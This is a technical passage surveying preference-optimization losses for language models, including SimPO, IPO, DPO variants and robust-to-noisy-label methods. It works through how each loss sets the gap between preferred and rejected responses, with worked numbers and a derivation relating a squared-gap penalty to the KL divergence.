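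Simple preference optimization, introduced in *SimPO* (2024), also subtracts a margin, but it drops the reference model. A response's reward is β times its average log-probability per token. Writing $m$ for the winner's reward minus the loser's, the loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(m - \gamma), \qquad m = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x),$$

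$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\sigma(\gamma - m)\,\nabla m,$$

where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser and $|y|$ a response's length in tokens. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the point of this reward is that it ranks responses as the model itself does when generating text, which DPO's reward often fails to do.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives typical γ values of 0.5 to 1.4 and describes the push as lasting until the winner leads by γ/β. By the formula, the push is still at half strength at that lead and fades out only beyond it. SimPO's β is on a different scale from DPO's because it multiplies a per-token average, and *SimPO* reports that values as large as 10 work better in some settings. With β = 10 and γ = 1, the push falls to half strength at a lead of 0.1 nats per token, or 20 nats in total for two responses of 200 tokens each.

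SimPO's loss contains no log-ratio gap, but for responses of equal length $L$ one can put it back. If the reference model gives the winner a head start of $s$ nats, then

$$m - \gamma = \frac{\beta}{L}\,h - \left(\gamma - \frac{\beta s}{L}\right).$$

This is the ODPO loss with coefficient β/L and an offset that depends on the head start. At the settings above, the offset is 1 − 0.05s, where s is the head start in nats. The offset is 1.35 for a winner that started 1000 times less probable than the loser, 0.65 for one that started 1000 times more probable, and negative once the head start exceeds 20 nats. Raising γ widens the gap in every pair, but SimPO pushes hardest, in absolute terms, where the reference model favored the loser.

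### IPO's case against DPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace DPO's overconfidence to its objective. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both maximize the log-odds that the model's response wins, minus a KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising the probability of winning from 99% to 99.6% adds about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. IPO maximizes the probability itself, minus the same kind of penalty. Because that probability can't exceed 1, the KL penalty still constrains the model even when one response always wins.

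Their standard illustration has three possible responses, which are equally likely under the reference model. The dataset has three comparisons, in which the first response beats both others and the second beats the third. When Tang and colleagues repeated this experiment at β = 1, the logistic and exponential losses produced a model that always gave the first response. The squared and hinge losses kept the model closer to the reference model. With the one-half form of IPO, the exact solution gives the three responses probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

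At β = 0.1, however, the same solution gives the first response a probability of 96%. A ceiling of a few nats on the gap rules out certainty, but with only three possible responses, it still allows one of them to take most of the probability.

Tang and colleagues reply that preferences between real responses are almost never deterministic, and that DPO behaves reasonably well when they aren't. That is true of people's preferences, but when each pair has only one label, the data still look deterministic. The reply therefore works only to the extent that labels on similar pairs act as additional labels for the same pair.

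Another objection is that IPO's squared loss is unnecessary. Asadi and colleagues show that IPO is equivalent to giving every pair a soft label of 62% and measuring the squared error in the log-odds. They attribute IPO's protection to the soft label alone, so cDPO, which keeps DPO's logistic loss, has it too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from the problem than DPO because, in practice, its separate reward model never fits the labels perfectly, which keeps the rewards finite.

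### Comparing the losses in training

In 2024, Tang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these losses, on a summarization task. An 11-billion-parameter judge model relabeled an existing set of summary pairs, and the researchers trained much smaller models on its labels with six losses and a wide range of β. As each model moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. The curves of win rate against KL divergence looked similar for all six losses, peaking at similar heights and distances.

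The squared loss and a variant that goes flat after its minimum did best with β near 1, and most of the other losses did best with β near 10, although the paper's separate breakdown for DPO puts its best value near 1. One would expect the squared loss to need a smaller β because, for small gaps, DPO behaves like Tang and colleagues' squared loss with half the β. At the same β, DPO therefore initially pushes toward a gap twice as wide.

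In a second test, they trained on the original human labels and used a PaLM-2 model as judge. The losses again performed about equally well. The choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss, and all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1.

These results suggest that a developer who tunes β and stops training at the right time doesn't need a ceiling on the gap. But in the first test a single model labeled every pair, so the data had none of the disagreement between raters that makes strong preferences risky. Both tests also measured win rates, and two models with very different gaps can have the same win rate.

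In later benchmarks, the capped losses have mostly scored lower. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat responses, of 15% for SLiC-HF, 20% for IPO, 25% for DPO and 26% for SimPO, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that IPO scored below DPO on the same model (38.3% versus 46.8%) but slightly above it on Mistral-7B-Instruct (24.0% versus 22.5%).

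For each prompt, Sun and colleagues sampled five responses and kept only the two that a reward model scored highest and lowest. This selection favors wide gaps, so their data contain few near-ties, where a ceiling should help most.

### Margins that differ from pair to pair

A fixed margin is the same for a near-tie and an obvious choice, whereas ODPO varies the margin with the responses' scores. Its early results are encouraging. Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive movie reviews and plotted each run's reward against its KL divergence. ODPO produced all of the runs that no other run beat on both measures when there were 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and two-thirds of them when there were 7,500. In that task, the same classifier set the margins and graded the results, so a large margin always reflected a large difference in the score used for evaluation.

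Several newer methods have no such scores and estimate which pairs deserve more. They don't agree on the answer.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) widens the gap between responses that are nearly tied. Its method, MADPO, first trains a reward model and then reweights the DPO loss on each pair according to that model's estimate of the margin. Suppose the reward model gives the first response a 60% chance of winning, and the amplification factor is 4, the maximum in one of Rho's tests. A label preferring the first response then gets a weight of 1.39, and a label preferring the second gets 0.41. If 60% of raters do prefer the first response, the weighted labels split 84 to 16, and the model trained with DPO learns an 84% preference for the first response.

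Rho barely shrinks the gap on obvious pairs, though it is meant to. According to the paper's Proposition 4.1, the target is the reward model's margin times a factor below 1. But under the weighting in its appendix, labels that strongly contradict the reward model keep their full weight and labels that agree with it keep at least half, so the scaled gap can shrink by at most log 2. At β = 0.1, a pair with a target of 100 nats under DPO keeps at least 93. If a pair has only one label, reweighting sets no finite target.

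Widening the gap on near-ties still improved the summaries. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, MADPO beat DPO by 31 to 35 percentage points (wins minus losses) and IPO by 65 to 68. A version that only widened near-ties did nearly as well as the full method, while one that only dampened obvious pairs did slightly better than DPO. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one task. They show that training harder on subtle differences can improve the output, but not that the strength of the resulting preferences matches how many people hold them.

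γ-PO, a method from Sun and colleagues, does roughly the reverse. It raises the margin on pairs where the model being trained already gives the two responses very different rewards, and lowers it on ambiguous pairs. The lowered margins are still positive, so the gap on ambiguous pairs widens less than under ordinary SimPO but more than it would with no margin. Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from 34.1% to 39.0%.

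The γ-PO paper also presents its method as a form of label smoothing that adapts to each pair, but its proof equates only the values of the two losses, not their gradients. In the paper's formula, when the preferred response already scores higher than the rejected one, raising the pair's margin corresponds to a positive smoothing parameter ε. But a higher margin strengthens the push toward a wider gap, while smoothing weakens it.

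The two methods of Yang and colleagues widen every pair. They want the model to become more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one, which DPO often fails to achieve when the reference model strongly favors the wrong response. One of the methods, E-CPOC, bases the margin on the winner's head start $s$ in the reference model:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\beta}{\tau}\log\left(1 + e^{\tau(\gamma - s)}\right),$$

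where γ is the lead that the winner should have and τ controls how sharply the margin switches on. With γ = 1 nat and a large τ, a winner that started 1000 times less probable than the loser has its curve shifted by 7.9 nats, and one that started 1000 times more probable by almost nothing. Their other method, CPO, makes the margin proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the two responses' probabilities. It scored 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO.

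| Method | What sets the margin | Pairs it widens most | Pairs it widens least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO | Scores of the two responses | Large score differences | Small score differences |
| MADPO | A separate reward model | Near-ties | Obvious choices, which shrink slightly |
| γ-PO | The trained model's own rewards | Pairs with a large reward difference | Ambiguous pairs |
| E-CPOC | The reference model's probabilities | Winners that began less probable | Winners that began more probable |

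Suppose people split evenly on a pair, but it has one hard label and its gap has drifted to 46 nats. γ-PO would raise the margin, because it treats a large gap as a sign of a clear preference. E-CPOC would add the most margin if the labeled winner were the longer response, since longer responses usually start out less probable. MADPO would handle the pair correctly only if its reward model, trained on the same labels, were not also overconfident about it.

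## Robustness to wrong labels: three mechanisms with different effects on the gap

Researchers call a preference-training method robust if it copes with wrong labels, which these methods do in three ways. Some train against the least favorable label probability within a range, which penalizes confidence directly. Others correct the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels, and a third group reduces the influence of pairs whose labels look wrong. The last two approaches usually produce a wider gap than plain DPO.

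### The least favorable label in a range

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a method called DPO-PRO for data with soft labels. Let $q$ be the recorded probability that the first response wins. DPO-PRO supposes that the true probability $p$ could lie anywhere in the range

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad |p-q| \le \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}.$$

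The left side of the first inequality is the chi-squared divergence between the two label distributions, and the developer chooses the radius ρ. Training minimizes the loss for whichever $p$ in the range makes it largest.

Finding that $p$ is easy because the soft-label loss is linear in it:

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h) = -\log\sigma(-\beta h) - p\,\beta h.$$

If the model favors the first response, so that $h$ is positive, the loss is largest at the low end of the range. If the model favors the second, it is largest at the high end. In both cases, moving from $q$ to the end of the range adds the same worst-case penalty:

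$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(q) + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|\beta h|.$$

DPO-PRO clips the range of $p$ to [0, 1], which sometimes makes the coefficient smaller. At ρ = 0.1, the clipping affects only pairs where the model favors one response and the soft label gives the other more than 91%. DPO-PRO adds negligible computation because it can calculate the worst $p$ from a formula and hold it fixed while computing the gradient.

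We can find the target by minimizing over the gap first and then maximizing over $p$. The minimax theorem allows this order because the loss is linear in $p$ and convex in the gap. For a fixed $p$, the best implied preference is $p$ itself, and the loss is then the entropy of the label, which increases as $p$ approaches $\tfrac12$. The worst $p$ is therefore the point in the range nearest $\tfrac12$, and the best implied preference is the same point.

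The target gap is zero if the range contains one half, which happens when $q$ is within $\tfrac12\sqrt{\rho/(1+\rho)}$ of one half (between about 0.35 and 0.65 at ρ = 0.1). But label smoothing leaves some gap on every pair that isn't an exact tie. The table shows the targets for ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.1.

| Soft label $q$ | Penalty coefficient | Target implied preference | Target gap (nats) | Gap without the penalty (nats) |
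|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.155 | 50% | 0 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.145 | 55.5% | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.126 | 67.4% | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | 80.5% | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 95.9% | 31.4 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | no limit | no limit |

Kim and colleagues describe the penalty as discouraging confidence where the preference signal is weak and permitting it where the signal is strong. That description fits the share of the gap that the penalty removes, which falls from 100% at $q$ = 0.6 to about a third at $q$ = 0.99. But the penalty removes more nats from strong preferences, almost 15 at 0.99 compared with 4 at 0.6. Although the coefficient shrinks as $q$ approaches 1, even a small change in probability near certainty corresponds to many nats.

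When the model ranks a pair wrongly, DPO-PRO strengthens the correction that cDPO weakens, because it penalizes the gap whichever response the model favors. If $q$ is 0.9 but the model favors the second response by 22 nats, the gradient weight rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

With a hard label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the coefficient is zero and DPO-PRO reduces to DPO. Most preference datasets have hard labels, so DPO-PRO changes nothing for them unless a developer first obtains soft labels. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several votes, querying a language-model judge repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. They also suggest smoothing the hard labels first. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, a correctly ordered pair then trains as it would under cDPO with ε = 0.195, while a wrongly ordered pair trains almost as if its label were hard.

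A further problem is that a suitable radius ρ depends on the number of votes. The standard error of a share based on $n$ votes is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, so a radius of $1/n$ covers one standard error on each side, and a radius of 0.1 suits a share based on about ten votes. A 60% majority among thousands of voters would be a well-established preference, but a radius of 0.1 would still erase it. Three unanimous votes, however, give $q$ = 1 and receive no penalty. Varying the radius with the number of votes would protect the 60% majority, but small unanimous votes would also need smoothing.

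### Correcting for a known rate of flips

In rDPO, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues keep the assumption of a known flip rate ε but replace the DPO loss with one that equals the loss on the true label, on average over the possible flips. Write $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ for the DPO losses on the recorded label and its reverse, as before, and $\hat\ell_+$ and $\hat\ell_-$ for the corrected versions. The requirement is

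$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell_+ + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell_- = \ell_+, \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell_- + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell_+ = \ell_-.$$

Solving these two equations, and using $\ell_- = \ell_+ + \beta h$, gives the rDPO loss:

$$\hat\ell_+ = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+ - \varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon} = -\log\sigma(\beta h) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta h.$$

The cDPO loss was $-\log\sigma(\beta h) + \varepsilon\beta h$, so the two methods add terms of opposite sign. The gradient weights show the same contrast:

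$$\text{rDPO: } \sigma(-\beta h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{DPO: } \sigma(-\beta h), \qquad \text{cDPO: } \sigma(-\beta h) - \varepsilon.$$

With λ = ε/(1 − 2ε), the rDPO loss is $(1+\lambda)\ell_+ - \lambda\ell_-$, and the DPO loss with the uniform-label penalty is $(1+\lambda)\ell_+ + \lambda\ell_-$. They differ only in the sign of the second term, so a single sign error in the code would turn one method into the other.

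On a pair with one label, both DPO and rDPO keep widening the gap. DPO's push fades as the gap grows, but the weight under rDPO with ε = 0.1 never falls below 0.125, so its loss has no lower bound. If the label is wrong, rDPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because fewer than half of the labels are wrong, so the average push is in the right direction.

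The correction works when many labels relate to the same preference. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response and 10% of the labels are then flipped at random. The first response wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in the data. With a very large number of labels, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the three losses give these results.

| Loss | Weight on one hard label at a gap of 0 | Weight on one hard label at a gap of 69 nats | Target with many labels | Target gap (nats) |
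|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.001 | 82% | 15.2 |
| cDPO | 0.40 | −0.099 | 75.6% | 11.3 |
| rDPO | 0.625 | 0.126 | 90% | 22.0 |

Under rDPO, the extra push of 0.125 raises the gap for 82% of the labels and lowers it for 18%. The net push is 0.08, which is the difference between the observed 82% and the true 90%. DPO learns the observed rate, and cDPO moves farther from the true rate because it counts the mistakes twice.

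However, the same 82% could come from a dataset with no mistakes, in which 18% of people prefer the second response. DPO would then estimate the majority correctly, and rDPO would overstate it. Vote shares alone can't distinguish these cases, so choosing ε partly means deciding whether to count a dissenting label as an opinion or an error.

For an observed share $q$, the target under rDPO is $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is sensitive to the assumed rate $\varepsilon$. On the 82% pair, ε = 0.05 gives a target gap of 17.8 nats and ε = 0.15 gives 31. At ε = 0.18 or above, the target reaches 100% and no finite gap minimizes the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 0.2 for most real annotation noise, and the top of that range is too high for this pair. Under cDPO, too large an ε makes the model too cautious, but the gap stays finite.

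Even with the correct rate, the correction can fail when there are few labels. With ten labels on the pair, the first response wins at least nine of them 44% of the time. The corrected target is then 100% or more, so the gap has no limit. Under DPO, the gap has no limit only if all ten labels agree, which happens 14% of the time.

The correction also adds variance. For a given gap, random flips give the DPO loss a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(\beta h)^2$, and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ multiplies this by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. For a simplified class of models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO needs roughly that many times as much data as DPO would with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. At 50% it is infinite, since the labels then contain no information. Their proof assumes that the model's parameters, and therefore its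 gaps, are bounded, which the loss itself doesn't ensure.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction applies to other losses. For IPO, it raises the target scaled gap for a single label from ½ to 1/(2 − 4ε). At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the unscaled target rises from 5 to 6.25 nats. The corrected hinge loss keeps decreasing beyond the margin, so it no longer limits the gap. A developer who wants both an unbiased correction and a limit on the gap could therefore start from IPO.

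### Less weight for suspect pairs

DPO gives extra weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label, which is useful if the model is wrong but harmful if the label is wrong. Many robust methods reduce the weight of such pairs, and most of these methods use the model's own implied preference to find the pairs.

The exact likelihood of a possibly flipped label already has this effect. Its gradient weight is

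$$\sigma(-\beta h)\cdot\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta h)}{\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta h)},$$

which approaches zero when the model strongly contradicts the label. cDPO loses this property by replacing the exact loss with an upper bound. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability differ from pair to pair. It also rescales DPO's gradient weight, where cDPO and rDPO add a constant.

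*ROPO* starts from a similar weight and works back to a loss. With the recorded winner as the first response, the weight is

$$w_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

The first factor sets the maximum weight to 1, and α controls how strongly the method discounts contradicted labels. The paper's main experiments use α = 14. Up to a constant factor, integrating the weight gives the DPO loss plus $\alpha\,\sigma(-\beta h)$.

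Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, instead change how the losses of different pairs combine. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\sigma(\beta h)}{\beta'}\right)\right],$$

where the average runs over the dataset. This multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by $\sigma(\beta h)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity over all pairs. The new coefficient β′ is separate from DPO's β. Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two pairs whose DPO losses are 0.1 and 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the multipliers are about 2 and 0, so the pair with the suspect label drops out. At their recommended default of β′ = 1, the multipliers are a milder 1.42 and 0.58.

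The table compares the complete gradient weights for one hard label at β = 0.1. The Dr. DPO column assumes an average implied preference of 50% across the dataset.

| Gap in favor of the recorded winner (nats) | DPO | Exact likelihood, ε = 0.1 | ROPO, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −46 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| −22 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
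| 22 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 46 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Every weight is positive, so each method keeps widening the gap in favor of the recorded winner, with no finite target for a single label. Once the model agrees with the label, ROPO's weight is about three to four times DPO's, although part of that difference is scale, which a lower learning rate would remove.

The mechanisms differ more when votes are split. The extra term in ROPO's loss, $\sigma(-\beta h)$, is one minus the implied preference for the recorded winner. Averaged over many votes, it is linear in the implied preference, so its minimum is at 0% or 100%. *ROPO* proves this and counts it as an advantage, because random flips of fewer than half the labels can't change which response has the majority. But the term also gives a 55% majority and a 95% majority the same target of 100%. The DPO part of the loss softens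 the result. With α = 14, a 55% majority produces an implied preference of 79%, and an 82% majority produces 98%. The paper acknowledges that the softer preferences from the DPO term could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO has exactly the same minimum as ROPO's extra term. Its loss is then minus the logarithm of the average implied preference, so minimizing it means maximizing that average. Any majority, however slim, leads to a gap without limit. At β′ = 2, the target gap is twice DPO's. In general, for β′ above 1, a share $q$ gives

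$$\beta h = \frac{1}{1-1/\beta'}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

So Dr. DPO makes the model more confident than the votes justify, unless every dissenting vote is a mistake.

ROPO goes further by periodically discarding the pairs with the highest losses, typically 20% of the data. If the discarded labels are minority votes, the remaining labels look more unanimous than the raters were. To keep the discarded pairs' prompts, ROPO samples new responses to them, pairs each with one of the original responses as the presumed winner, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss.

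Some methods reverse suspect labels instead of discarding them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a reliability weight, where 1 means trusting the label, ½ means ignoring it and 0 means reversing it. Labels the model agrees with keep a weight of 1. A reversed label pushes the model further in the direction it already favored, so if the model was wrong, the method reinforces the mistake.

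Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well anyone can tell from a single label whether it was flipped. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being flipped, and someone knows exactly what share of people prefer each response. If 90% prefer the first response, that person will still be wrong 10% of the time about whether the label was flipped. If 60% prefer it, the error rate is 40%. Label errors are therefore hardest to detect in near-ties, where a wrong guess is also most likely to create a preference that people don't share. In the paper's language-model runs, at most half of the labels that the method flagged had been flipped.

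Using the model to judge its labels can also create a feedback loop. Luo and colleagues observe that down-weighting contradicted labels widens the gaps in the next round of training, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more labels. They therefore divide each scaled gap by a measure of the typical spread before applying the threshold. This stabilizes the share of flagged labels but doesn't limit the gaps.

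None of these methods is designed for an attacker who chooses which labels to flip for maximum effect. Flipping a label changes a pair's gradient weight by exactly 1 at any gap, from $\sigma(-\beta h)$ to $-\sigma(\beta h)$. In simple models, the damage a flip can do therefore depends on the two responses and not on the model's current preference. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this property to remove or down-weight the pairs whose flips could do the most damage. This also removes some correct labels, and the paper's error bounds account for the resulting bias separately from the bias caused by the flipped labels that remain.

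### Worst cases over the whole dataset

Dr. DPO's formula maximizes the average log-likelihood over all data distributions close to the observed one, so it selects the most favorable case, in which the labels agree best with the model. Wu and colleagues nevertheless present it as distributionally robust optimization, which means training for the worst case among those distributions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives Dr. DPO's weights explicitly from the maximization. It also shows that a smaller β′ lowers an upper bound on the size of each update, because the weight moves to pairs on which the model has little left to learn. The updates are conservative in that sense, but they still widen the gap.

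*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLDPO, which does train for the worst case. It considers every reweighting of the data within a fixed KL divergence of the original. The worst-case reweighting multiplies each pair's weight by a factor proportional to $\exp(\ell_+/\tau)$, where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, the two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 get multipliers of 0.58 and 1.42, the reverse of Dr. DPO's.

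Giving more weight to contradicted labels shrinks the gap on contested pairs. If τ stays fixed and training recomputes the weights at each step, the target for a share $q$ is

$$\beta h = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Every finite target gap is half of DPO's at τ = 1 and one eleventh at τ = 0.1, so the pairs keep their order and relative strength. A pair with a single hard label still has no finite target, because the method has no opposing label to emphasize.

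The next table compares all of these losses at β = 0.1, with many votes on each pair in every column except the first. DPO-PRO uses the vote share as its soft label, and the ROPO row leaves out filtering.

| Method | One hard label (nats) | 55% of votes for the first response (nats) | 82% of votes for the first response (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no limit | 2.0 | 15.2 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 22 | 1.6 | 11.3 |
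| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | no limit | 0 | 8.4 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | no limit | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | no limit | 2.5 | 22.0 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | no limit | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Dr. DPO and KLDPO use opposite weights because they make different assumptions about labels that contradict the model. Dr. DPO treats these labels as probable errors. With KLDPO, Xu and colleagues are concerned with people whose preferences are underrepresented in the training data, and a label that contradicts the model may be the most informative one about those preferences. On data with many annotation mistakes, KLDPO would give those mistakes extra influence.

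In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) measure the distance between distributions by total variation, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. They are mainly concerned with a change in the prompts between training and use. In a batch of ten pairs with a radius of 0.2, the pair with the highest loss goes from 10% of the weight to 30%, and the two pairs with the lowest losses drop to zero. Those two usually have the widest gaps in favor of the recorded winner. The method stops widening these gaps for that step, but it doesn't narrow them.

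Kim and colleagues object that protecting against changes in the whole distribution is too conservative, since the worst case may put weight on prompts and responses that almost never occur. They prefer to protect only against label errors, which they expect to persist however much data a developer collects. The objection is weaker against KLDPO and the total-variation method, which in practice only reweight pairs already in the dataset. It applies more directly to WDPO, Xu and colleagues' other method, which uses the Wasserstein distance and so also covers altered versions of the data.

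In practice, WDPO adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes slightly. By the chain rule, that sensitivity is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ times the sensitivity of the gap itself. Training can lower the penalty either by making the gap less sensitive to the input or by widening the gap until $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is close to zero, so the penalty has no particular target value for the gap. The guarantees for WDPO and KLDPO are weaker than for DPO, because halving the bound on the error takes about 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close that difference.

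## Why it matters that the responses are the model's own samples

The methods so far act on whatever pairs the dataset contains. If a developer instead samples both responses from the model being trained, a penalty on the gap also acts as implicit regularization. For small gaps, it pushes the model in the same direction as RLHF's explicit penalty on KL divergence from the reference model, and its weight translates into a KL coefficient.

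### The squared gap inside a smooth loss

Tang and colleagues expand their general loss $f(\beta h)$ around a gap of zero:

$$f(\beta h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2.$$

The slope $f'(0)$ is negative, so the middle term widens the gap in favor of the recorded winner. The last term ignores who won and resists a gap in either direction. For DPO the expansion is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h) \approx \log 2 - \tfrac12\beta h + \tfrac18(\beta h)^2.$$

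At β = 0.1 and a gap of 10 nats, the second-order approximation gives a loss of 0.318, close to the true loss of 0.313. At 46 nats it gives 1.04, but the true loss is 0.010. The hinge loss is a straight line near zero, so it has no squared term there.

The uniform-label penalty is the sum of the DPO losses for a label and its reverse, so the linear terms cancel:

$$R \approx 2\log 2 + \tfrac14(\beta h)^2.$$

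For small gaps, then, the penalty is a constant plus a multiple of the squared gap.

### From the squared gap to the KL divergence

Leave out the prompt and write $d(y) = \log\pi(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for a response's log-ratio and $s(y) = \nabla\log\pi(y)$ for the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. The KL divergence is the average of $d(y)$ over the model's own samples. A change in the parameters alters both the log-ratios and the distribution of samples, so its gradient has two parts:

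$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}[d(y)\,s(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)].$$

The second part is zero. It equals the gradient of the sum of all response probabilities, and that sum is always 1.

Now draw two responses independently from the current model and treat them as fixed data. The gap is $h = d(y_1) - d(y_2)$, and its gradient is $s(y_1) - s(y_2)$ because the reference model doesn't change. Therefore

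$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(d(y_1)-d(y_2))\,(s(y_1)-s(y_2))\big].$$

Multiplying out gives four products. The two mixed ones, such as $d(y_1)\,s(y_2)$, average to zero, because the draws are independent and $s$ averages to zero. The other two are equal, because both responses come from the same distribution. What remains is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 4\,\mathbb{E}[d(y)\,s(y)] = 4\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

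A case with two possible responses confirms the factor of four. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The model's only parameter is the log-odds of the first response, which is now log 4 = 1.386. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to this parameter is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.222. Two independent samples differ 32% of the time, and the gap between them is then plus or minus 1.386 nats. With the sampling held fixed, the derivative of the mean squared gap is 0.32 × 2 × 1.386 = 0.887, four times as large.

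Only the gradients match in this way. The mean squared gap itself is 0.615 here, while four times the KL divergence is 0.771.

Holding the sampling fixed is essential. If the derivative also counted how the parameter changes the chance of drawing different responses, it would be 0.518 instead of 0.887. Once the first response's probability passed about 92%, the derivative would turn negative, and training would push the model further from the reference model, because doing so makes identical pairs more likely and those have no gap. Ordinary training code avoids this because it treats sampled text as fixed data.

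Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020), in *VarGrad*, had proved the core of this result for variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. Their log-variance loss is half the variance of the log-ratio between the two distributions. Variance is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws, so the loss is a quarter of that mean squared difference. Its gradient equals the KL gradient, again provided the sampling stays fixed during differentiation.

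Tang and colleagues cite that result, but their formula gives half the squared gap the same gradient as the KL divergence. The gradient should be twice that according to their own variance identity, but they drop a factor of 2 in the appendix when they differentiate the square. The error doesn't change the gradient's direction, but anyone using the formula to convert a penalty weight into a KL coefficient would get half the correct value.

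### The penalty's weight as a KL coefficient

For small gaps, the uniform-label penalty with weight λ contributes $\lambda\beta^2 h^2/4$, apart from a constant. On fresh, independent pairs its expected gradient is

$$\frac{\lambda\beta^2}{4}\cdot 4\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = \lambda\beta^2\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL},$$

so it acts as a KL penalty of weight λβ². With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.125 (the equivalent of ε = 0.1), the weight is only 0.00125.

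That looks negligible, but the gradient of the DPO loss also contains factors of β. Suppose the DPO loss and the penalty act on the same fresh pairs, labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and reward differences are small. The chance of winning is then about one half plus a quarter of the reward difference, and the combined gradient is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta(1+2\lambda)\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\Big].$$

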